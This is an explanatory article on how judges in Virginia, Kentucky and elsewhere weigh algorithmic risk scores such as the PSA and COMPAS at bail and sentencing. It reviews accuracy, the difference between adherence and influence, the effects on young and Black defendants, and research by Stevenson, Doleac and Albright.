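# How judges weigh algorithmic risk scores, and whether written warnings change it

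## Risk scores in court and what it means to weigh one

A criminal risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to commit another offense or miss a court date. Many courts in the United States give judges these scores soon after an arrest, when the judge decides whether to release the defendant or hold them in jail until trial, and again after a conviction, when the judge chooses a sentence. The judge reads the score alongside the rest of the file and is almost always free to depart from it. Since 2016, Wisconsin has required that scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS come with a written statement of their limits when they are given to a sentencing judge. Whether such a warning has any effect depends on how judges use the scores.

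Probation and parole departments first used risk assessment tools to plan supervision and treatment. Courts later began using them in sentencing amid a national push to reduce reoffending, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin recounted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). By the time of that decision, Kentucky's statute required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, while Indiana's highest court had only encouraged trial judges to use one. Judges who must consider a score need not follow it. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, states have made the tools advisory.

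### From recorded facts to a recommendation

Developers build a risk score by searching old case files for facts that preceded an outcome and correlate with it. These facts need not cause the outcome. Each fact is worth points, the points add up to a score, and cutoffs sort the scores into categories such as low, moderate and high. A jurisdiction may then attach a recommended action to each category.

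The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for decisions before trial, shows these steps well because its point tables are public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013. The developers gathered 1.5 million case records, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. They could use about half of the records, and settled on nine factors. Court staff fill in the factors from official databases. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to count juvenile records or anything the defendant reports in an interview. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide. Many counties elsewhere use it too, including Milwaukee and Dane counties in Wisconsin, according to APPR's *Implementing the PSA*.

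Take an invented defendant, aged 22, under arrest for shoplifting. He has one charge still pending from an earlier arrest, one misdemeanor conviction, and one missed hearing in the past two years. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points:

| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
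| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Sum | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

If he had turned 23 before the arrest, his point total for new arrest would drop to 5 and his score to 4. His job, health and remorse do not affect his score. The present charge counts only toward the violence flag, and only if it is violent, so a person with a clean record who faces a very serious charge can score low.

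Each jurisdiction writes its own grid to turn the scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the grid as matching pairs of scores with levels of supervision. Under Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, the invented defendant falls in Release Level 3, with weekly check-ins. If he were 23, he would fall in Level 2 and check in at least twice a month.

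Another court could attach a different recommendation to the same score. In Boone County, a defendant with the top score of 6 for new arrest is still placed in Release Level 3, where the grid puts the chance of staying free of arrest at 70 percent. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary "No Release Recommended", and certain charges raise the recommendation a level whatever the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises against both practices. Cutoffs are also policy choices. According to *Assessing Risk*, Virginia set the cutoff on its sentencing worksheet at the point where full compliance would divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison. A judge who overrides a recommendation therefore departs from a local policy, but may accept the prediction behind it.

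COMPAS assesses more than the PSA does, and its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), discloses less about it, treating the weights behind the scores as a trade secret. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. It draws on an interview as well as the criminal file, and it pairs the risk scores with a separate assessment of needs such as housing and drug treatment. A Wisconsin judge sees three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale from one to ten. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score ranks a person against a comparison group of offenders. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score of 4 means that about 60 percent of the group look riskier and 30 percent look less risky. The same person could get a different score against a different group,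 and a 10 does not mean that reoffending is nearly certain.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, reports values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. For tools that courts use at sentencing, the range is 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

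Risk scores can sort people into groups with different rearrest rates, but they leave a great deal of doubt about any one person. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services found an AUC of 0.71 for COMPAS among people on probation. Police rearrested 16.9 percent of those in the low category, 32.7 percent in the medium and 53.8 percent in the high. Nearly half of the "high risk" group had no new arrest during the study. Arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police never learn of many offenses, and the number they do learn of varies with how heavily they patrol an area.

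### Agreement with a score and influence by it

The simplest way to study how judges use a risk score is to count how often their decisions match its recommendation. This share, called adherence, can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a county's rules recommend release for 100 defendants, and judges who see the score release 70 of them. Adherence is 70 percent. If judges in the same county who see no score release 66 of 100 similar defendants, the score's influence is 4 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the score, because the score is based on the defendant's record, which judges also consider.

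Risk scores can also influence judges who often don't follow their recommendations. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that Virginia judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the worksheet marked for diversion, yet a score just under the cutoff lowered the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points.

The *Loomis* case is an example of the opposite kind. When the trial judge ruled out probation for Eric Loomis, he cited the COMPAS result, which was high on all three bars. At a later hearing he explained that he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If so, the score agreed with his decision but did not influence it. But he may have been wrong, and nobody can rerun the hearing to check. Measuring a score's influence requires comparing judges' decisions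 with those the same judges would have made without it, and a tally of court files does not supply that comparison. Researchers have to find or create similar cases in which the score was missing or different.

An average can also hide a score's influence. If a score leads judges to release four more low-risk defendants and jail four more high-risk ones, the number of people jailed stays the same even though eight cases came out differently.

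### A simple model of reliance

One line of arithmetic keeps these ideas apart:

decision = *a* + *w* × score + other facts

Here "decision" means severity, for instance months in prison. The term *a* is the judge's starting point. The other facts, each with its own weight, include the charge, the harm to the victim and anything else that influences the judge. The term *w* is the judge's reliance on the score, meaning how much the sentence rises with each additional point when everything else is the same. If *w* is 2 months, two defendants who score 3 and 8 but are otherwise identical receive sentences 10 months apart. If *w* is zero, they receive the same sentence. Judges don't actually compute this, and *w* can vary between defendants. A judge who follows the score for older defendants and disregards it for younger ones has two values of *w*, which is called selective deference.

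A judge can rely heavily on a score without it changing the sentence much. Without a score, the judge would guess the defendant's risk, and the score may take some of the weight the judge would have given that guess. In that case, the score changes the sentence only to the extent that it differs from the guess. If *w* is 2 months, a score of 8 adds 2 months if the judge would have guessed 7, and nothing if the judge would have guessed 8.

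A warning about the score matters if it changes *w*, but it could easily change something else. Suppose a paragraph on the flaws of risk assessment makes judges more lenient, and they take 3 months off every sentence, whatever the score. Then *a* has fallen but *w* has not changed, so the gap between the defendant with a 3 and the defendant with an 8 is still 10 months. Researchers who compared average sentences with and without the warning would find an effect, but they would be wrong to interpret it as a change in reliance on the score. To detect a change in reliance, they have to vary the score too.

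A warning that lowers *w* helps only if it moves *w* closer to the weight the score should get. If the score should count for 2 months a point and the judge gives it 3, a warning that lowers *w* to 2 corrects the error. If the judge gives it 1, the same warning may lower *w* to one half and make the sentence less appropriate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote that its cautions would help judges assess "the appropriate weight to be given to the risk score," but it did not give a figure. The right figure depends on how accurate the tool is for the people in that court and on how much the score adds to what the judge already knows.

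Critics of risk scores tend to fear that judges defer to them too much, while supporters tend to fear that judges defer too little. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on automated advice when other information should count as well. A number on a chart, produced by a formula that neither side in a case can inspect, seems likely to encourage this bias. The legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, whom the Wisconsin court quoted, argued that officials who do not know the limits of these tools are likely to misuse them.

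Supporters of risk scores fear that judges ignore useful information. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with the predictions of an algorithm they had built. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. In simulations, releasing defendants according to the algorithm's ranking cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because the algorithm was more elaborate than the point sheets most courts use. If judges discard scores that are better than their own guesses, *w* is already too low, and a warning that makes them more skeptical does harm.

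### Why an override is hard to call a mistake

A judge who departs from a risk score may know something that the tool does not record, such as a gang tattoo or a convincing show of remorse. The judge may also be tired or dislike the defendant's manner. These overrides look the same to an observer. Outcomes only partly show which overrides were right, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to detain him.

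Bail law in some places confines the judge to the risk of flight or of a new arrest, so a score for those outcomes bears directly on the decision. Sentencing is harder because the judge must also consider the crime already committed. Retributivists hold that offenders should get the punishment they deserve for what they did, while utilitarians hold that punishment is meant to prevent crimes, by this offender or by others whom it deters. The most influential compromise, as *Assessing Risk* explains, is Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism," in which what the offender deserves sets the maximum sentence and the offender's risk may count within that limit.

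A judge might imprison a burglar with a risk score of 2 who tied up an elderly householder, and give probation to one with a score of 9 who broke into an empty garage. Both decisions go against the scores, but the judge has not necessarily misjudged either burglar's risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the omitted payoff problem. Researchers observe the decision, but they cannot infer the judge's prediction from it unless they know what else the judge was trying to achieve.

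The aims of sentencing conflict most clearly over age. Youth is among the best predictors of new crime, so it adds points to nearly every risk score, but by long tradition it also lessens blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient toward young defendants with high scores. They interpret this as a conflict of goals, and suspect that earlier studies overestimated how much an algorithm could improve on judges because those studies treated such decisions as prediction errors. They expect judges to be just as reluctant to jail young defendants at bail hearings, whatever the law allows judges to consider there. If they are right, even bail decisions are a less clean test of how well judges predict than they appear.

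The weight a score deserves can change within a single hearing. Loomis's presentence report, the background report the judge read before sentencing him, recommended using the scores to choose whom to treat and what conditions of supervision to set. It also cautioned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender should go to prison. By that standard, *w* should be above zero when the judge sets the terms of supervision and zero when the judge decides the length of the prison term.

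## Virginia's sentencing records: when judges followed the score, and for whom

Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, according to *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan. The state also has records of every felony sentence since 1995. Stevenson and Doleac used those records for what they describe as the first study of how a risk score at sentencing changed outcomes, compared with what judges did without one. They released a working paper in 2019 and published a revised article in 2024.

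### From a prison reform to a checkbox

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crimes and required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. To free up prison beds, it also told a new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to study whether risk assessment could steer 25 percent of nonviolent offenders toward other punishments. The commission took this to mean a quarter of those who would otherwise be incarcerated, according to *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, an evaluation by Kleiman, Ostrom and Kauder (2004) for the National Center for State Courts. The commission tested a first version of the risk assessment in six of the state's 31 judicial circuits in the late 1990s and launched a revised one statewide on July 1, 2002.

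The statewide tool predicts whether an offender will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The commission built it from a sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It applies only to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent conviction and for whom the guidelines already recommend jail (up to 12 months) or prison (more than 12 months). Points come from the type of offense, any additional offenses, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felonies and earlier incarcerations as an adult.

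A probation officer or a prosecutor fills in the worksheet after the conviction. The judge receives it in a packet whose cover page shows the sentence range that the guidelines recommend. Whoever fills in the form checks a box directly below the range, labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", if the score is below the cutoff. The judge mostly sees a yes-or-no recommendation, because the score itself is on a later page and the packet doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

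Judges in Virginia can ignore the recommendation without explaining why. They must write down a reason when they depart from the guidelines, but when the box is checked, both diversion and a sentence in the ordinary range comply. Diversion can still mean jail, because a shorter jail term counts as diversion when the guidelines recommend prison. Kleiman and colleagues followed 555 diverted offenders from the pilot and found that 45 percent had received some jail time.

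Age counts heavily toward the total. Suppose two men with larceny convictions differ only in age and past incarceration. One is 24 and has received probation for every earlier offense. The other is 55 and has been incarcerated five times. The worksheet adds 13 points for being under 30 and 9 points for having five or more prior incarcerations, so the younger man scores 4 points higher. If the older man's total is 2 points below the cutoff, he gets a checked box and the younger man does not.

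### How often judges agreed with the box

In the pilot, judges diverted 270 of the 485 offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, or 56 percent. They followed the recommendation more often for fraud (65 percent) than for larceny (40 percent). They also diverted 404 of the 1,558 offenders it did not recommend. Altogether they diverted a third of the eligible offenders, more than the legislature had asked for, but the tool had not recommended most of those they diverted.

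Stevenson and Doleac found that after the statewide launch, judges followed 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion and diverted 16 percent of the defendants without a checked box. The 16 percent figure is less certain, because *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention, cites the same study as reporting that judges overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of recommendations against it.

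In the 2019 figures, judges followed the tool's recommendation about 70 percent of the time, counting both kinds of recommendation, and they did so about as often in the pilot. Most of that agreement involved defendants whose box was unchecked and who went to jail or prison. Before the tool existed, judges were already incarcerating nearly four in five eligible defendants, so they would have agreed with it most of the time without seeing it.

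### What happened at the cutoff

To tell whether the score influenced judges or just matched what they would have decided anyway, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores were just below and just above the cutoff. These defendants are nearly alike, but only those below the cutoff have a checked box. If sentences jump at the cutoff, the box is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, fits one line to the cases below the cutoff and another to those above, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

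The method fails if officials adjust the scores to put defendants on the side of the cutoff they prefer. A prosecutor who wanted prison for someone could perhaps find a reason to add a point. If that happened often, defendants just above the cutoff would differ from those just below it in other ways too. Stevenson and Doleac found no jump at the cutoff in age, sex, race, type of offense, recent convictions or the recommended sentence.

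Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be sentenced to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. In the appendix to their 2024 article, Stevenson and Doleac estimate the difference in length at 1.75 months, with a margin of error of about 1.6 months either way. The average sentence was nearly 11 months.

This is good evidence that the box influenced sentences, at least for people near the cutoff, but it does not show whether judges were more lenient with defendants who had a check, harsher with those who did not, or both.

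### What changed statewide

Settling that requires a comparison with the years before the tool. A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading, because other things in Virginia may have changed at the same time. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared the change among eligible defendants with the change among defendants the tool did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the incarceration rate falls from 80 to 77 percent among eligible defendants and from 60 to 57 percent among everyone else. Both rates fall by 3 points, so the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and nothing in the earlier years suggested otherwise.

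The tool was meant to reduce incarceration but did not measurably do so. The incarceration rate among eligible defendants changed by 0.3 percentage points relative to other defendants, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Sentence length did not change measurably either. The estimates in the 2024 appendix are slightly higher, but most remain within the margin of error.

The totals stayed level because judges lengthened some sentences and shortened others. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score each defendant would have received, including those whose cases came before the tool, and compared sentences across five equal groups ranked by that score. Relative to the middle group, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth and fell by about 7 percent for the least risky, though the fall is less certain. Judges already gave longer sentences to higher-risk defendants, and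 the tool made the slope between risk and sentence steeper, as in the simple model of reliance. A direct estimate in the 2024 appendix shows the slope rising by roughly a quarter after the tool arrived.

If judges became more lenient toward defendants with a checked box and the average did not change, they must have become harsher toward those without one. They seem to have read an unchecked box as a recommendation for incarceration, although formally it left the guidelines range the same.

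### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that jailing more high-risk people and fewer low-risk people reduced crime, although this should reduce crime even if the number in jail stays the same. Their main 2019 estimate was that the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about 1 percentage point. The only hint of a benefit was a small drop in new felony charges over five and seven years, but the corresponding estimates in the 2024 appendix are slightly above zero.

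For people near the cutoff, incarceration prevented more crime than it caused. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that time behind bars made the high-risk group more likely to offend later. Defendants just above the cutoff spent more time locked up than those just below, but were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. After seven years, they were still 6 points less likely.

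Another possibility is that the score was not very informative. Its AUC in the 2024 appendix is 0.579, near the bottom of the range for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac used machine learning to build their own score from many more facts about each defendant, including race, and reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures to the narrow group the tool covers. Everyone in it committed a fairly minor nonviolent felony, so it lacks easy comparisons, such as one between a 70-year-old leaving prison after decades and a 19-year-old with a drug conviction.

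The change in sentencing was also too small to have a visible effect on crime. Among 1,000 eligible defendants, the 2019 estimates imply about six more people behind bars from the riskiest fifth and about four fewer from the least risky. Stevenson and Doleac also estimate that a year of incarceration prevents a new felony charge in that year for about 27 percent of people in the top third of scores and 14 percent in the bottom third. Together, these figures suggest one fewer person charged per 1,000, while the margin of error on reoffending is about ten per 1,000. This calculation is rough because it leaves out changes in sentence length. The study is strong evidence against large gains like those Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for bail, but it could not have detected a small gain.

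The box's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Training sessions may have kept the tool in judges' minds at first, or judges may have tried it and learned little from it. The records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Virginia has kept the tool, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) has a section comparing judges' sentences with the tool's recommendations. State law also requires judges to announce in court that they have reviewed the guidelines forms.

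### A tool for longer sentences that came with shorter ones

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in July 2001, which was meant to increase recommended sentences and never recommends a shorter one. The commission developed it from 579 cases to predict rearrest for a sex offense or another crime against a person within five years. It has three cutoffs, which raise the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent.

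Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just above the lowest of these cutoffs were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and received sentences about 34 percent longer. Yet among people convicted of rape, the overall incarceration rate fell by about 5 percentage points after Virginia adopted the tool, and sentences became about 24 percent shorter, because judges' leniency toward people with low scores outweighed their severity toward people with high scores.

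Stevenson and Doleac favor a political explanation. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, but almost never for locking up someone harmless. A low score gives them a second opinion to cite if that happens, as several judges told the researchers. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They also considered whether the tool had taught judges that low-scoring offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. But it only ranks offenders against one another and gives no reoffending rates, so it is hard to see how judges could have learned this from it.

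A later article, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), compares rape with sexual assault. Sentences for sexual assault went up. For that crime, unlike rape, the reform raised the bottom of the recommended range as well as the top, which made leniency harder to justify. The contrast fits the idea that judges use a low score to defend a lenient sentence when the guidelines leave room for one.

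The size of the drop in sentence length for rape is uncertain because there were only about 250 cases a year. With three years of data instead of five, the estimated drop is about 12 percent and could be due to chance. The political explanation is also inferred from a pattern and some conversations, since the records don't directly measure what judges feared. If it is right, a score can influence judges even when they learn nothing about the defendant from it.

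### Leniency toward the young

Defendants under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older ones to be classed as low risk, even when the guidelines recommended the same sentence. To see whether this hurt them, Stevenson and Doleac extended their before-and-after design to compare the change for eligible defendants in the two age groups. Relative to older defendants, younger defendants' incarceration rate rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences by about 12 percent. The 2024 appendix gives a similar percentage increase in sentence length, equal to a little under a month.

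Judges' overrides spared young defendants most of the increase they would have faced if judges had followed the tool every time. In a simulation in which judges always followed it, the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Their sentences rose by 53 percent relative to those of older defendants according to the 2019 paper's introduction, and by about 45 percent according to its results section.

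Judges did this by treating young defendants more leniently. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, they diverted those under 23 about 7 percentage points more often than older ones. The difference was nearly identical whether or not the box was checked. In the 2024 appendix, young defendants received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence, and judge.

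Judges seem to have responded to the box in the usual way when the defendant was young, and then been more lenient because of the defendant's age. The numbers fit this account better than selective deference. In the simple model, an equal discount on both sides of the cutoff means that young defendants have a lower starting point, *a*, and not a lower weight on the score, *w*. The jump at the cutoff supports this. Among defendants under 23, crossing it raised the chance of incarceration by 7 percentage points, about the same as for everyone. That estimate is very imprecise, with fewer than 3,000 young defendants, but it gives no sign that judges ignored the box for them.

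Stevenson and Doleac interpret the discount for youth as leniency toward people who are less to blame, not as a mistake about risk. The discount barely changed when they accounted for their own, more detailed prediction of each defendant's risk. Judges also diverted women about 4 percentage points more often than men with the same score, which could reflect similar leniency, perhaps out of concern for the women's children.

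That last test covers only risk that shows up in the records. Judges may also have been right that many young defendants were safer than their scores suggested. In the years before the tool, 16.3 percent of eligible defendants under 23 had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, compared with 16.2 percent of all eligible defendants, even though judges locked up the young less often and so left them more time to offend. Similarly, in the pilot, Kleiman and colleagues followed 555 diverted offenders and found that 13.0 percent of those under 28 had a new conviction, compared with 14.2 percent of older ones.

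Neither comparison is decisive. Young defendants have had less time to build up a record, so they may look no riskier as a group even if youth itself raises risk. And judges had chosen to divert the pilot's young offenders, perhaps because they seemed promising. But the figures make it harder to assume that judges knowingly accepted a much higher risk out of mercy. The discount probably reflects both judges' values and their assessment of risk, and we can't tell from sentencing records alone how much each contributes.

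### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac put more emphasis on the simulations in the 2024 article. Its abstract presents strict adherence as a trade: less incarceration overall, but increased sentences for youth. The appendix shows how far the result depends on what "strict adherence" means, since a recommendation for "alternative punishment" does not name a sentence. It tests four rules:

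| Sentence with a checked box | Sentence without one | Incarceration, all eligible | Sentence length, all eligible | Incarceration, under 23 relative to older | Incarceration, Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | What the judge actually gave | −19 points | −40% | +12 points | +3 points |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison, otherwise none | What the judge actually gave | −7 points | −12% | +8 points | 0 points |
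| 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison, otherwise none | Average for that score and recommended sentence | +5 points | −20% | +11 points | −2 points |
| No jail or prison | Average for that score and recommended sentence | −7 points | −51% | +16 points | +1 point |

Sentences get shorter under every rule, but more people go to jail under the third. An average sentence is rarely zero, so under that rule a defendant without a check serves some time even if a judge would have given no jail time.

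The figures for young defendants are relative to older ones. Under the first rule, incarceration falls by 19 points overall while the gap between young and old widens by 12. Young defendants would still go to jail or prison less often than before, but their rate would fall by less than that of older defendants, who have most of the low scores. Under the third rule, young defendants would be worse off than before, because holding them to the average for their score removes the discount that judges give them. The case against strict adherence on behalf of the young is therefore much stronger if the rule also binds judges when the box is empty, which Virginia's tool was never meant to do.

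### Race

The worksheet does not include race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that prior incarcerations, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap. Critics object to items such as employment and marital status because being out of work or single is not a crime.

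A racial gap in risk scores does not necessarily widen the racial gap in sentences, because judges may already have been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores. Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in the difference between Black and white defendants' sentences, but they could not rule out a moderate one. Sentences for Black defendants may have risen by as much as 12 percent relative to those for white defendants. The estimates in the 2024 appendix are about as uncertain.

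Judges differ widely in how much they use the tool, and only half said in a survey that they always or almost always consider it. Stevenson and Doleac therefore selected the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff. Among these judges, the incarceration rate for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants after Virginia adopted the tool, and their sentences became about 17 percent longer. The sentence-length result held under five of the six methods they tried for selecting judges, but the incarceration result was weak throughout.

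This effect is not firmly established. The jump for any one judge is based on few cases, so some judges were probably classed as responsive by chance. Judges who do respond to the score may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac call the finding a red flag and decline to generalize from it.

Part of the widening came from the scores and part from how judges used them. The tool did not recommend diversion for defendants with high scores, whose box was left unchecked. Judges still diverted 16 percent of them, but they diverted Black defendants about 3 percentage points less often than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, a sizable gap given how few were diverted. Among defendants with a checked box, the gap was half as large and could be due to chance.

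The 2024 appendix finds a similar pattern in sentence length. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence before the same judge. Accounting for Stevenson and Doleac's more detailed risk prediction, which included race, did not change this gap. Judges may have reacted to facts missing from the records, as they may have with young defendants. But youth is an accepted factor in deciding how much someone is to blame and race is not, so a racial difference that the recorded facts do not explain is much harder to defend.

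Virginia later revised the worksheet and removed the items on employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterward. By then the box had little measurable influence on sentences, so the result is weak evidence of what the same revision would do in a court where judges follow the score closely.

### Prosecutors, missing scores and places in treatment

Prosecutors, defense lawyers and juries also shape the sentences these findings describe. Juries set the sentence in about 2 percent of Virginia's felony convictions, and judges do so after trials without a jury in about 10 percent. The rest come from guilty pleas, often after a deal between the prosecutor and the defense. A deal can set the exact sentence, and a judge who rejects it must hand the case to another judge. Nobody has good data on how many deals set the exact sentence, though Stevenson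 and Doleac heard that such deals are common.

The prosecutor can see the score during the negotiations and may have filled in the worksheet. The jump in sentences at the cutoff could therefore come partly from prosecutors making better offers to defendants with a checked box. Prosecutors may also account for some of the leniency toward young defendants and harshness toward Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that they use "judges" as shorthand. Their results measure the score's influence on Virginia's courts, and only indirectly the weight a judge gave it.

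Only about 70 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible had a completed risk worksheet. A few of the others were probably ineligible for reasons the records do not show, but in many cases court staff seem to have skipped the form. Commission staff said this was more likely when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence. The before-and-after estimates include defendants without a score, so they understate the effect on people who received one. The comparison at the cutoff excludes defendants without a score, so it overrepresents cases in which the judge had a real choice and may overstate how much the box mattered in Virginia's courts as a whole.

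A judge who agrees that a defendant is low risk may also have no program to send him to. Brandon Garrett, Alexander Jakubow and John Monahan tested this idea in *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders* (2019). Stevenson and Doleac summarize the study as suggesting that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment. If so, some overrides reflect a shortage of programs rather than distrust of the score. Even where programs existed, they did not always offer much help. Many probation officers told Kleiman and colleagues that diversion had come to mean drug tests and unannounced home visits more than counseling.

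Counties with more treatment may also have different judges, prosecutors and defendants, so the link between treatment and diversion does not prove that opening a clinic would increase diversion. A shortage of programs also does not easily explain who benefited from overrides. Young defendants received shorter sentences than older defendants with the same score, even though defendants before the same judge generally have the same local programs available.

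## Court records from bail decisions in Kentucky and elsewhere

Bail decisions show more clearly than sentencing how judges use risk scores. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge is supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring him back to court and keep the public safe. That leaves less legal room for the mercy that Virginia's judges may have shown young offenders, so a judge who overrides a score is more likely to have assessed the risk differently.

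Judges who agree about a defendant's risk can disagree about bail. For example, two judges may both think a defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court, but only one may think that justifies jail.

As at sentencing, the public mostly sees the mistakes of lenient judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Because he was detained, nobody can know whether he would have returned to court if released.

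### Kentucky's 2011 law

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the case to a judge, who decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, these officers used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Totals of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. The officers told the judge the category but not the points.

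Suppose a defendant has a case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanor conviction (2), an earlier missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). His 13 points rate him as moderate risk. If the officer cannot verify that he has a job or some other means of support, he gets one more point and is rated high risk.

In June 2011 the state legislature changed these calls to reduce the number of people in jail. Judges now had to consider the risk category, which they had previously been free to ignore. The new law also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

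This was a large change, because about 90 percent of cases fell in the low or moderate categories, but judges had been requiring no money bail in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

Megan Stevenson, a law professor who co-wrote the Virginia study, was the first to measure what happened after the law took effect, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She tracked statewide release rates and looked for a sudden change when the law took effect. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The increase was larger among defendants in the low and moderate risk categories. The share released from jail at all rose much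 less, because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have managed to pay it.

The change faded, as it did in Virginia. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the median Kentucky judge's override rate at about two-thirds.

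Stevenson's method measures the combined effect of everything that changed in June 2011, when a law of about 150 pages took effect. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have changed the mix of defendants judges saw. The fading of the effect is also hard to attribute to habit alone, because Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013 and judges in the later years were responding to a different tool.

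### What a recommendation adds to a score

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Most courts introduce the two together, so researchers can't tell which influenced judges. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk categories before the state introduced the recommendation in June 2011, and the checklist behind those categories stayed the same.

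Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offenses for which police were now supposed to issue citations. She used high-risk defendants as the comparison group because they received no recommendation. Relative to this group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31 percent. Judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations after the increase.

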